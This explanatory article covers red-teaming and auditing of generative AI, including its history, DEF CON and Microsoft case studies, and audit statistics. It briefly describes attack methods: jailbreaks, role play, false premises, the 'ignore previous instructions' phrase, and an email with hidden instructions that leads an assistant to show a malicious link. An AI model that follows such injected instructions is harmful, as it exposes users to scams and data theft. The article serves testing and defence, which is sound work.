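# Red-Teaming and Auditing of Generative AI: How Structured Audits Differ from Ad Hoc Red-Teaming

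## What do red-teaming and auditing mean?

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of a system or an organisation against stated claims or standards that ends in a reported conclusion. Developers of generative AI, governments and outside researchers use both to judge whether a system is safe to release and to keep in use. Red-teaming comes from the military and auditing from finance, but in AI the two now overlap so much that some researchers count one as a type of the other.

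### Why generative models are hard to test

A generative model learns the patterns in a large body of material and produces new material of the same kind, such as text, images, audio or computer code. A language model, the type behind chatbots like ChatGPT, writes its answer one small piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software normally picks one of the more likely pieces at random, so the same question may get different answers.

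A model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan gives one prediction per borrower, and a tester can count its errors once the lender learns who repaid. Writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Andrew Eichen explains that generative systems are hard to score this way because they create new content, and because a slight change in the prompt (the user's input) can change the output. Testers also can't try every prompt, because the space of possible inputs is "effectively unbounded", according to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026).

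After getting an answer, a tester still has to judge whether it is harmful. Park and colleagues point out that this depends on who asked and what that person will do with the answer. They cite mushroom-foraging books on Amazon, allegedly written by AI, that told readers to identify species by smell or taste. Foraging experts consider this advice life-threatening, but a filter for abusive language would not flag it.

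### Red-teaming, from war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) begins its history of red-teaming in 1812, when the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the US military's formal use of the term "red team" to the 1960s at the latest.

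After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, the US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. Its manual has had two titles, *The Red Team Handbook* and *The Applied Critical Thinking Handbook*. This kind of red team looked for ways a plan could go wrong while there was still time to change it, and might never attack anything.

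Computer security gave the term a more literal meaning, although accounts differ on when. Majumdar and colleagues credit the US National Security Agency in the 1980s. The CyberWire's *First principles red team blue team operations* describes an earlier case. In 1971 the US Air Force hired James Anderson to run "tiger teams" against the Multics operating system, and his 1972 report set out a method for breaking into such systems. Today, a security red team uses a real attacker's tactics against a particular computer system or network. Success is usually easy to recognise, because the team either got in or did not.

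Red-teaming was used on machine learning systems before chatbots became popular. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) notes that in October 2020 Microsoft, the US non-profit research organisation MITRE and eleven other organisations published a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. But the term became common only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, at the hacker conference DEF CON, over 2,000 people, according to Park and colleagues, tried to break chatbots made by several companies, including Google and OpenAI.

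Singh and colleagues found that most red-teaming of generative AI follows four steps. An organiser assembles a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, and invites them to draw out undesirable behaviour. The group does this mostly by writing prompts, by hand or with software. Someone then analyses the results to reduce the misbehaviour and to test future models.

CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) calls the definition of red-teaming "fuzzier" for AI than for computer security. The paper draws on a workshop that the Georgetown University research centre held in December 2024. Participants could not point to any best practices, and what it means to "break" a model remained unclear. Some people who did red-teaming in other fields think the word is now a misnomer. They told Singh and colleagues that reducing red-teaming to prompting discards what those fields had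 learned. Majumdar and colleagues also complain that companies test a finished model for flaws when a red team should have questioned the project from the start.

### A definition that outlived its order

Much of the literature takes its definition of red-teaming from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined it as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws and weak points in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. These flaws could include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and openings for misuse.

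The breadth of this wording and its use of the word "structured" both matter for telling red-teaming from auditing. Under the definition, dedicated teams using adversarial methods do the work only "most often", so a test could qualify without any attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy remarked on this breadth in *AI hacking in the White House's executive order*. The order also barely explains "structured". Feffer and colleagues point out that it does not specify which risks the exercise should catch, who should take part and with what resources, or how testers should document and report what they find.

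President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Researchers kept using the definition, and Majumdar and colleagues' version from later that year follows it almost phrase by phrase. Trump's own order on testing, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, does not contain the term. That order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A White House official said the framework was ready by its deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking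 powers* (2026).

### Auditing, from accounts to algorithms

In a financial audit, an outside accountant checks a company's accounts against accounting rules and publishes an opinion on them. Investors rely on the opinion because they will never see the underlying records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that users, insurers and governments are in a similar position with AI companies. Many of the facts that bear on safety are confidential, often for good reason, and take expertise to interpret.

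Algorithm audits developed separately. Researchers and ordinary users, usually without access to a company's code or records, fed varied inputs to a working system and looked for patterns in its outputs. Some companies began to invite these audits. In 2021, Twitter launched an "algorithmic bias bounty", asking the public to look for bias in its image-cropping software. Research on such audits, reviewed by Park and colleagues, found that people who use a system every day notice failures that experts miss.

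These separate origins partly explain why "AI audit" now has two meanings. For Park and colleagues, AI auditing is systematically probing a system with diverse inputs to uncover failures. Anyone with a chatbot account and a methodical approach could do it. Brundage and colleagues follow the accounting tradition and define an audit as a "systematic, evidence-based process" in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is assurance, which means giving people who cannot check for themselves justified confidence that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets the standards that apply to it.

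Brundage and colleagues also distinguish three words that people often use interchangeably. Evaluation is any activity that measures or describes the properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it. Verification is checking whether a specific claim or commitment is true. Assessment is any work that involves either or both, and an audit is one kind of assessment.

Suppose a developer announces that its model refuses 95% of requests for help writing malicious software. A researcher who sends the model a few thousand such requests and measures how often it refuses is carrying out an evaluation. Checking whether the developer's test logs support the 95% figure is verification. Neither is yet an audit, which requires the examiner to use evidence to systematically assess a defined set of claims or standards and reach a conclusion that outsiders can use.

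Brundage and colleagues ask for more from audits of "frontier" AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the most capable. They want the auditor to be a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. The audit should cover the products on sale and also the company's internal use of its models, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety. Some of what they describe does not exist yet, and the upper two of the paper's four levels of assurance are not yet feasible. The paper advocates such audits, and its many co-authors include staff of organisations that already test developers' models.

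### Where the two overlap

In earlier work on computer security, Wood and Duggan wrote that red-teaming "is not an audit", a line quoted by Feffer and colleagues. They warned that treating it as one could reduce the information people share about possible vulnerabilities. Engineers who expect to be judged rather than helped have a reason to keep quiet about weak spots.

Park and colleagues take the opposite view and call red-teaming "a form of AI auditing". In their experiment, 71 people they call auditors tried to make a shopping assistant misbehave, and the researchers counted the successful attacks. A security professional would probably call this red-teaming. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, it is an evaluation, because the participants did not examine any company's records or claims.

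Red-teaming is ad hoc when nobody has fixed the criteria, sampling plan or reporting rules in advance, but many exercises fix at least some of these. In the definition given by the essay *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), the tester probes "methodically", as an adversary would. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, sets out eight phases from planning to remediation (making changes in response to findings) and emphasises findings that others can reproduce.

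A test by Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, shows the value of such planning. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) advises testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start, and to score the user's request separately from the model's response. Scale ran 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, produced a violation on 44% of them. Every closed model from the leading developers stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. The fixed set of prompts and shared definition of failure made it possible to compare the models, which a collection of anecdotes would not have done.

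Ad hoc red-teaming and structured audits differ in degree, and an evaluation can be strict in one respect and loose in another. It may have criteria but no plan for covering the system's uses, or careful records but no overall conclusion. The DEF CON event falls in the middle. Its organisers limited each participant's time and gave access only through an interface for sending prompts. According to Feffer and colleagues, crowds working under such limits tended to favour attacks that succeeded easily, so harder kinds of attack may have gone untested.

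Whether testing counts as an audit does not depend on who does it. A developer's own staff can audit a system, though ideally not the staff who built it, and outsiders can red-team without a plan. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which brings in universities, independent researchers and regional experts. This widens the range of people looking for flaws but does not make their work an audit. Governments also test as outsiders. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have examined models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

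Bing's chatbot was tested in a fairly ad hoc way both inside and outside Microsoft. The company's experts worked in open-ended rounds and used early results to decide where to look next. After the chatbot became public, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published an account of a conversation with it in February 2023, under a headline that called the experience deeply unsettling. DeepMind's test of its language model Gopher was also internal but much more structured. Language models wrote the attacks, and an automatic classifier scored the replies for offensiveness. This made the criterion explicit but limited the test to the kinds of offence the classifier had learned to recognise. None of the examples in the table is an audit as Brundage and colleagues use the word.

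| | Ad hoc | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal** | Microsoft's experts probe Bing Chat in open-ended rounds | DeepMind tests Gopher with machine-written attacks and an automatic scorer |
| **External** | Kevin Roose converses with Bing's chatbot and publishes the result | Scale AI puts 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts to models from different developers and compares violation rates |

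## How is a generative model red-teamed, and what can that not show?

A red-teaming exercise starts with a guess about what could go wrong. The failures it can find depend on that guess, the choice of testers, their methods, and how the results are judged and recorded.

Two accounts describe this work from the inside. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write about their own employer, Microsoft, whose AI red team dates from 2018 and had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Ten worked at technology companies, two of them as outside contractors, five were university researchers, and two worked on government projects. The interviewees complained about things that companies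 rarely publish, but they were few, all in one country, and mostly had less than a year's experience.

### Choosing what to imitate

Microsoft's team describes each attack under five headings. The *system* is the model or application under test. The *actor* is the person the testers imitate. *Tactics, techniques and procedures* are the stages of the attack, the methods used at each stage and the steps needed to repeat the attack. The *weakness* is the flaw that lets the attack work, and the *impact* is the harm that results.

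Bullwinkel and colleagues apply the scheme to an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer, the actor, sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and shows the user a malicious link. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the text they are processing. The impact might be stolen data or malware on the user's computer.

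The team advises testers to start with the impact and work backwards, because that ties the exercise to harm that could happen in practice. The same model might help one customer write fiction and another summarise patient records, and a mistake in a patient summary is far more dangerous. Testers can also skip attacks that rely on abilities the model lacks, such as encoded instructions for a small model that can't read encoded text.

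Red-teamers can play ordinary users as well as attackers. In one operation, Microsoft's testers asked an image generator for pictures of people at work, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the images by hand. Fifty pictures from one prompt can reveal a tendency that a single picture of a male boss could not. The published case study shows four of the images and gives no counts, so readers can't tell how biased the generator was.

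Some testers have little say in what they look for. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees worked on a social media platform's comment-writing bot, on a team of four that divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. Another tested a government chatbot against four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms. Such a list makes failure easy to define, but a harmful answer that contains none of the words will pass. When the researchers asked testers whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers that varied from teenagers to "only consumers" of the company's shopping platform.

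### Finding testers

For their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues examined six publicly documented red-teaming exercises: the tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the 2023 public challenge at DEF CON. Some had a specific target, such as risks to national security, but more had the general aim of finding "harmful" behaviour. Some ran for one round and others, like the Bing Chat test, for several. They found three types of team, which differed in the time and access they had.

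| | Experts | Crowds | Automated attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who or what attacks** | People chosen for their knowledge of a field such as security, law or healthcare | Paid online workers or visitors to an event | Language models that write the attacks |
| **Time and access** | Six to seven months in two cases; sometimes a version of the model without safeguards | About 30 to 50 minutes per task; prompts and replies only | Limited mainly by computing power; usually full access to the model |
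| **Main strength** | Can explore complex harms in detail | Bring many backgrounds and ways of using a chatbot | Can try a very large number of prompts |
| **Main weakness** | The choice of experts decides which risks get attention | Drift towards whatever is quick to break | Miss harms that the automatic scorer does not recognise |

None of the six exercises gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and plenty of time. Feffer and colleagues thought this combination might cover more kinds of risk if experts helped assess the results.

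Testers' own experience also affects what they find. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups tried to make a model produce stereotypes. They made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were too ambiguous to classify. The work was tiring, and effort scored highest of the six aspects of workload that participants rated.

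Red-teaming results also depend on the language of the prompts. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, compares attempts to extract a secret phrase from a chatbot. This took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English, but one simple question worked immediately in Khmer. Microsoft found that refusals in its Phi-3.5 models carried over well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, although the models' safety training was only in English. But language models are trained on much more text in those languages than in Khmer, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not assume that the result would hold for languages with less training text.

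Inside companies, the choice of testers often depends on who is available. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) notes that red-teaming competes for time within product release cycles, and that policy analysts, product managers and specialists in other fields increasingly share the work. Ren and colleagues found that red-teaming often fell to students and recent graduates. One red team consisted of four part-time interns. In another project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the "blue team", the group that defends the system.

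### Attacking by hand and by machine

Most attacks on language models use ordinary language. A tester may ask the model to play a role, build a false assumption into a question, or approach a forbidden subject gradually over several messages. A jailbreak is an attack that bypasses a model's safety training. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email.

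Researchers have also developed attacks that use a model's internal calculations to find an input that will produce a chosen output. These attacks need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial developers don't give. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often worked as well, and sometimes better. They recommend trying simple methods first, since real attackers are more likely to use them.

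Automation lets a team try many more prompts. Of the 104 research papers in Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey, 42 combined trial and error with AI, usually by having a model write test prompts or look for errors in another model's answers. Only 20 relied on people alone, while 28 targeted a particular part of a system or its training, and 14 used a program to alter a prompt until something went wrong. Microsoft built a free tool, PyRIT, that rewrites prompts, runs known types of attack, scores the replies, and can repeat an attack to estimate how often it works.

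The people who build these attacks tend to treat the task as a search. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports how 22 people described creating or reusing collections of attack prompts. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three came from industry. Twenty wanted to explore as many different prompts as possible without collecting ones that differed by only a few words. The other two treated red-teaming as detecting a known kind of bad content, with labelled examples to check against.

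Nineteen of the 22 tested only single messages. Participants in the stereotyping study took an average of 6.7 exchanges per attack, so a tool that sends one prompt and scores one reply would have missed many of their methods.

Testers in companies are also wary of automation. Of the 15 people whose views Ren and colleagues counted, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. However, one tester used ChatGPT to rewrite a single piece of misinformation in many different ways, and his whole team adopted the method.

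Even a fully automated exercise depends on a person's instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues tested how much the wording of those instructions matters in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026). They adapted instructions from five real exercises to three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each version and used them on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another model scored the replies, and 20,812 were usable.

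The kind of harm named in the instructions affected attack success almost as much as the choice of target model. Changing the harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model. More detailed instructions sometimes made attacks less successful. On the best-defended of the five models, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but only 5.3% did when the instructions named a particular poison, because the specific request triggered the model's refusals.

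Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harmful behaviour (21.7%, compared with 14.4% without them) and less often when they defined harm (15.1%, compared with 18.7%). These two results are weaker evidence because only some of the five original texts had examples, and only some had definitions, so other differences between the texts could explain the gaps. The attackers were also models, and people might respond differently to the same wording.

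### Judging and recording the results

Someone has to decide which outputs count as failures. Microsoft's team found that a language model can make simple judgments, such as whether a reply contains sexual content or hate speech, but the team needed specialists for medicine, computer security and weapons. It is also working with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for judging how a chatbot responds to a user in distress.

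Some judgements remain disputed even among experts. Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey separates harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, from outputs that are unacceptable in any context, such as leaked private information. Of the 104 papers in the survey, 69 dealt only with the first kind and 19 only with the second. Unless testers publish their definition of harm, a high failure count may therefore mean little to a reader who defines it differently.

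Reviewing the outputs can also harm the testers. Most of the companies Ren and colleagues heard about offered no formal psychological support. One interviewee said managers had gradually moved women into checking AI-generated pornography after men complained that the work was affecting them. Bullwinkel and colleagues say testers need mental health support and a way to step back from such work.

A useful record lets someone else repeat the attack, so Microsoft's scheme includes the procedure. At Microsoft, the red team identifies the risks and the product teams develop the fixes, but in several organisations in the interview study, the same people did both.

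Outsiders usually see much less. Only three of the six exercises in the 2024 survey led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one to a published full set of attacks, 38,961 in total. Organisers often disclosed what they paid crowd workers, but none gave the full cost of an exercise. Developers who described fixes had no standard way to report whether these had worked. All six exercises found problems, but no developer withheld its model as a result.

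### The DEF CON challenge

The 2023 challenge at DEF CON is unusually well documented for a mass exercise. According to the organisers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people used 156 laptops over two and a half days to test models from eight developers. Each had 50 minutes to attempt as many as possible of 21 challenges, which appeared in random order. The challenges included making a model reveal a hidden credit card number, invent a landmark, or defend human rights violations. Participants submitted the conversations they thought had worked, and independent judges awarded points. The top three each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

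The slides *Generative Red Team Challenge* give the organisers' first data, covering 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of them and the judges accepted 2,702, which is 42% of the submissions and 15% of all the conversations. (The slides give the first percentage as 45.39%, which does not match their own counts.) Neither percentage shows how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the participants were trying to cause failures and chose which conversations to submit.

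Coverage was also uneven. The credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations, while a challenge about "overcorrection", in which a model treats a majority and a minority group inconsistently, drew 191. Random order did not prevent this because participants could choose which challenges to spend their 50 minutes on.

Some patterns were still informative. ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses* reports that the judges accepted 76% of submissions for faulty maths and 61% for false geography, but only 20% for excusing human rights violations. The well-known trick of telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Questions containing a false assumption worked much better. Qatar is not a significant iron producer, but when one contestant asked about the effects of it being the world's biggest, the chatbot described the country's large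 reserves of high-quality ore.

People often ask such questions by accident. The organisers' later report, summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), concluded that innocent users could steer a model into telling them what they wanted to hear. According to the same report, the event could not rank the models because the data did not identify the developers, and because some developers had supplied research models with little safety training while others had supplied complete systems with extra layers of protection.

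Later exercises changed the design. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes an exercise at DEF CON in 2024 in which participants earned bounties for showing that a model's documentation needed correcting. In spring 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest on AI agents, which are models that can take actions as well as write. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts to elicit 44 harmful behaviours from 22 models. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The larger scale produced many more examples, but people competing for $171,800 in prizes still don't behave like ordinary users.

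### Why leave an exercise open-ended?

An open-ended exercise can find failures that nobody thought to specify. In all six of Feffer and colleagues' cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The developers had already tested these models in other ways, including automatic toxicity measures and human ratings.

Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, makes it easy to compare models but measures kinds of harm that its designers already understood. A model with new abilities may cause new kinds of harm. To test whether a persuasive model could run scams, Microsoft's team connected one to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, creating a system that could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. No existing benchmark would have led to that test, although once a red team has found a problem,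 others can build a benchmark for it.

One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees described a weakness his team had found outside the model itself. The team was testing weather-forecasting software and began by generating fake disaster reports. The testers then found a way into the system behind the software and paused the sensors that supplied its data. A list of forbidden words would not have led them to this weakness. The managers had enjoyed the fake reports, but they were furious about this discovery and ordered the team to stop.

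### What a red team cannot show

Finding a failure proves that it can happen, but does not show how common it is. Because a model's answers vary, testers may not know how often the same prompt would succeed, and Bullwinkel and colleagues add that testers rarely know why it worked or which similar prompts would work too. Repeating a prompt many times gives a rate for that prompt. Estimating a rate for ordinary use would also require a sample of what ordinary users ask, and red teams deliberately test other kinds of prompts.

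Other people often can't repeat a red-teaming exercise. Feffer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied in thirteen ways, including length, the expertise required of testers and whether they defined harm. Two exercises could look for the same harm in the same system and have almost nothing else in common. Some published accounts of red-teaming didn't describe the instructions. Organisers have good reasons to keep some attacks secret, but they could still describe what they asked testers to do.

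A report of few or no failures is especially hard to interpret. The testers may have stopped too soon or looked in the wrong places, and an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", in the words of the 2026 paper. Theoretical work cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues shows that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will produce it. Safety training can make such prompts harder to find, but one team's failure to find them doesn't mean they don't exist.

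Testers may also have reasons not to look very hard. Ren and colleagues found that red-teaming often began only after developers had built the software, when a serious flaw would be expensive to fix and might delay the release. On the fifth day of one exercise, a manager hinted that the testers should let the blue team win. Another interviewee thought that testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model became predictable and less creative. A third was told to skip attacks that already appeared online, on the assumption that the engineers would have fixed those, so the exercise would have missed any that still worked.

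These weaknesses led Feffer and colleagues to warn in 2024 that red-teaming could become "security theater", a display that reassures people without making them much safer. They accepted that companies might use it effectively in private, but objected to offering such a loosely defined practice as the answer to every concern a regulator might raise. They based their warning on six exercises from the early years of chatbots, and on public documents that may have left out much of the work. Still, the 2026 review found that reporting remained patchy, and again argued that organisers should disclose their instructions.

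### Looking beyond the model

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate too much on the model. They call testing the model "micro-level" red-teaming and want companies to add a "macro-level" version that follows the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. During maintenance, it would check whether anyone would notice the system slowly getting worse. At retirement, it would ask what happens to the stored data and to people who still depend on the service. The team would include engineers, lawyers, managers and specialists in the field where the system will operate.

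In one video-processing application, Microsoft's testers found that an outdated component could let an attacker reach internal resources by uploading a malicious file. The flaw was outside the AI model, so prompting the model would not have revealed it. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) urges AI red teams to learn from computer security and to test the parts of a system that aren't AI.

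The case is weaker for the rest of the proposal. Majumdar and colleagues do not test their seven-stage method, and they acknowledge that practices from computer security may not transfer well to probabilistic systems. A wider remit also makes full coverage harder. A team that can't try every prompt would also have to examine training data, suppliers, monitoring and management decisions, and would need a way to decide which of these to leave out.

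## What does the structure of an audit add?

Like a red team, an auditor can't examine everything, but must decide in advance what to cover and tell readers what was left out. The auditor also sets the criteria, plans the sampling, keeps records, avoids conflicts of interest, states a conclusion and follows up on the findings. A test that omits any of these steps is more likely to mislead the people who rely on it.

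In an invented example, an online shop has a chatbot that answers customers' questions about orders, deliveries and refunds. The shop hires a red team, whose members hold 5,000 hostile conversations with the chatbot. In 25 of them, they get it to promise a refund that the shop doesn't offer or reveal details of another customer's order. The shop now knows that these failures can happen, and its engineers have 25 transcripts to work from. It still doesn't know how often the chatbot fails with ordinary customers, because none took part.

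### Saying what to examine

The shop's chatbot includes a language model, the shop's written instructions, a connection to the order database and a filter that blocks some replies. If the testers use a copy without the filter, their results apply to a different product from the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means examining part of a system and drawing a conclusion about the whole. They want auditors to confirm that the system they tested matches the one in use, including its settings.

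Red teams need to know this too. Feffer and colleagues list questions for organisers, starting with which version of the model the team will test, which safeguards that version already has and what stage of development it has reached. Later questions cover how much risk is acceptable and who will be responsible for the fixes. An organiser who settled all of these beforehand would no longer be running an ad hoc exercise.

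A clearly defined scope can still be the wrong one. A 2021 New York City law required audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group. In an earlier report, CDT (2025) advised assessors to define their goals first and then choose a scope that fits those goals. It also pointed out that an independent assessor's review may be vague, and that a company's own staff may learn a lot by investigating something very specific.

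The shop's auditor might cover English conversations about orders, deliveries and refunds, and exclude break-ins to the database. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list exclusions and the reason for each, such as a lack of time or a company's refusal to give access. Readers would then know not to treat the shop's audit as evidence that the database is secure.

### Fixing the criteria first

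If no one defines a failure before the shop's managers read the red team's 25 transcripts, the managers might decide that a mistaken promise of a refund was only generous customer service, which would lower the failure count. A tester who wanted a more alarming result could raise the count by including every rude reply.

The auditor avoids this by writing down, before the test, what counts as a failure and how often failures are allowed. A conversation fails if the chatbot states a refund or delivery policy that the shop doesn't have, or reveals another customer's information. The limit might be 0.5% of conversations. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, a practice from the sciences in which researchers record their questions, measurements and criteria for success before they see any results.

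Suitable audit criteria are often missing. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues that many ways of evaluating AI are too abstract to put into practice and lack concrete standards. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI are detailed enough for an audit.

A criterion can also be precise but useless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of defining an unsafe reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply this rule consistently, but it would have nothing to do with safety.

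The paper by Chouldechova and colleagues is mainly about attack success rates, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. People use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another, but the rates may measure different things. One team might try each attack once, while another tries it 50 times and counts it as successful if any try works. An attack that works 1% of the time would score about 1% in the first test and 39% in the second. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging two medical treatments by one's two-year survival rate and the other's three-year rate. They ask testers to define what counts as success, which harmful requests the test should represent, and what resources the attacker has.

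### From failures to a rate

To learn how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use, the auditor draws 3,000 conversations at random from the past month and grades each one against the definition. Six fail, which is 0.2%. A different random sample would probably give a slightly different figure, so the auditor also calculates a 95% interval of about 0.07% to 0.44%. If auditors repeated this method many times, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

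The whole interval lies below 0.5%, so the chatbot meets that limit. If the shop had set a limit of 0.1%, the auditor couldn't tell whether the chatbot met it, because the true rate could be above or below it. A larger sample might settle this. With 12 failures in 6,000 conversations, the rate would still be 0.2%, but the interval would run from just over 0.10% to 0.35%, and the auditor could conclude that the chatbot does not meet the stricter limit.

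The red team's failure rate of 0.5% (25 failures in 5,000 conversations) isn't comparable to the shop's 0.5% limit, because the limit applies to customers and the red team was trying to cause failures. A bigger red team or a contest as large as Gray Swan's would have the same problem.

The auditor's interval assumes, among other things, that the conversations are independent of each other. If the 3,000 conversations came from only 300 customers, one customer with an unusual problem might account for all six failures, and the sample would contain much less information than 3,000 independent conversations. Drawing each conversation from a different customer would help.

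The grader must also be reliable. If the grader missed two failures, the true count would be eight, the top of the interval would rise to about 0.53%, and the auditor could no longer say that the chatbot met the 0.5% limit. If the grader instead wrongly failed one good conversation in every thousand, about three of the failures in this sample would be false, half of the total. With so few failures, it makes sense for a second person to check them all, along with a random selection of the conversations that passed.

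The result also assumes that use stays the same. A sample from a quiet month may not represent the weeks before Christmas, when more customers ask about late deliveries. If the shop replaces the underlying model, the old sample no longer represents the current chatbot.

Before release, a developer has no real conversations to use in measuring how often a model misbehaves. A method called Deployment Simulation estimates this rate using conversations that resemble real use. But *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that direct tests of this kind have trouble measuring very rare failures.

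### What is a clean result worth?

Suppose the auditor had found no failures at all. How reassuring this would be depends on how likely the auditor was to see one.

If each conversation independently has a probability *p* of failing, the chance that *n* conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 0.1%, an auditor who reads 3,000 conversations has a 95% chance of seeing a failure. With a rate of 0.01%, or one conversation in 10,000, the chance is only 26%, so the auditor will probably see no failures.

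The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result. The auditor looks for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring, by setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05. For small values of *p*, the answer is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 conversations it is 0.1%. (This bound puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The intervals for the chatbot split it between two sides, and the same method would give about 3.7/*n* after a clean result.)

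| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 3,000 conversations | Failure-free conversations needed to bring the upper bound down to this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost certain | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 26% | About 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 3% | About 300,000 |

In practice, tests often stop well short of the larger numbers. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failures, and comments that "zero is not a rate". In its example, a model had no failures either before or after additional training, so nobody could tell whether the training had made failures rarer. A much larger set of runs showed that it had. The paper proposes a cheaper method that makes the failure more common and then estimates the original rate, but it works for one prompt at a time, so it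 would not by itself produce a rate for all of the shop's customers.

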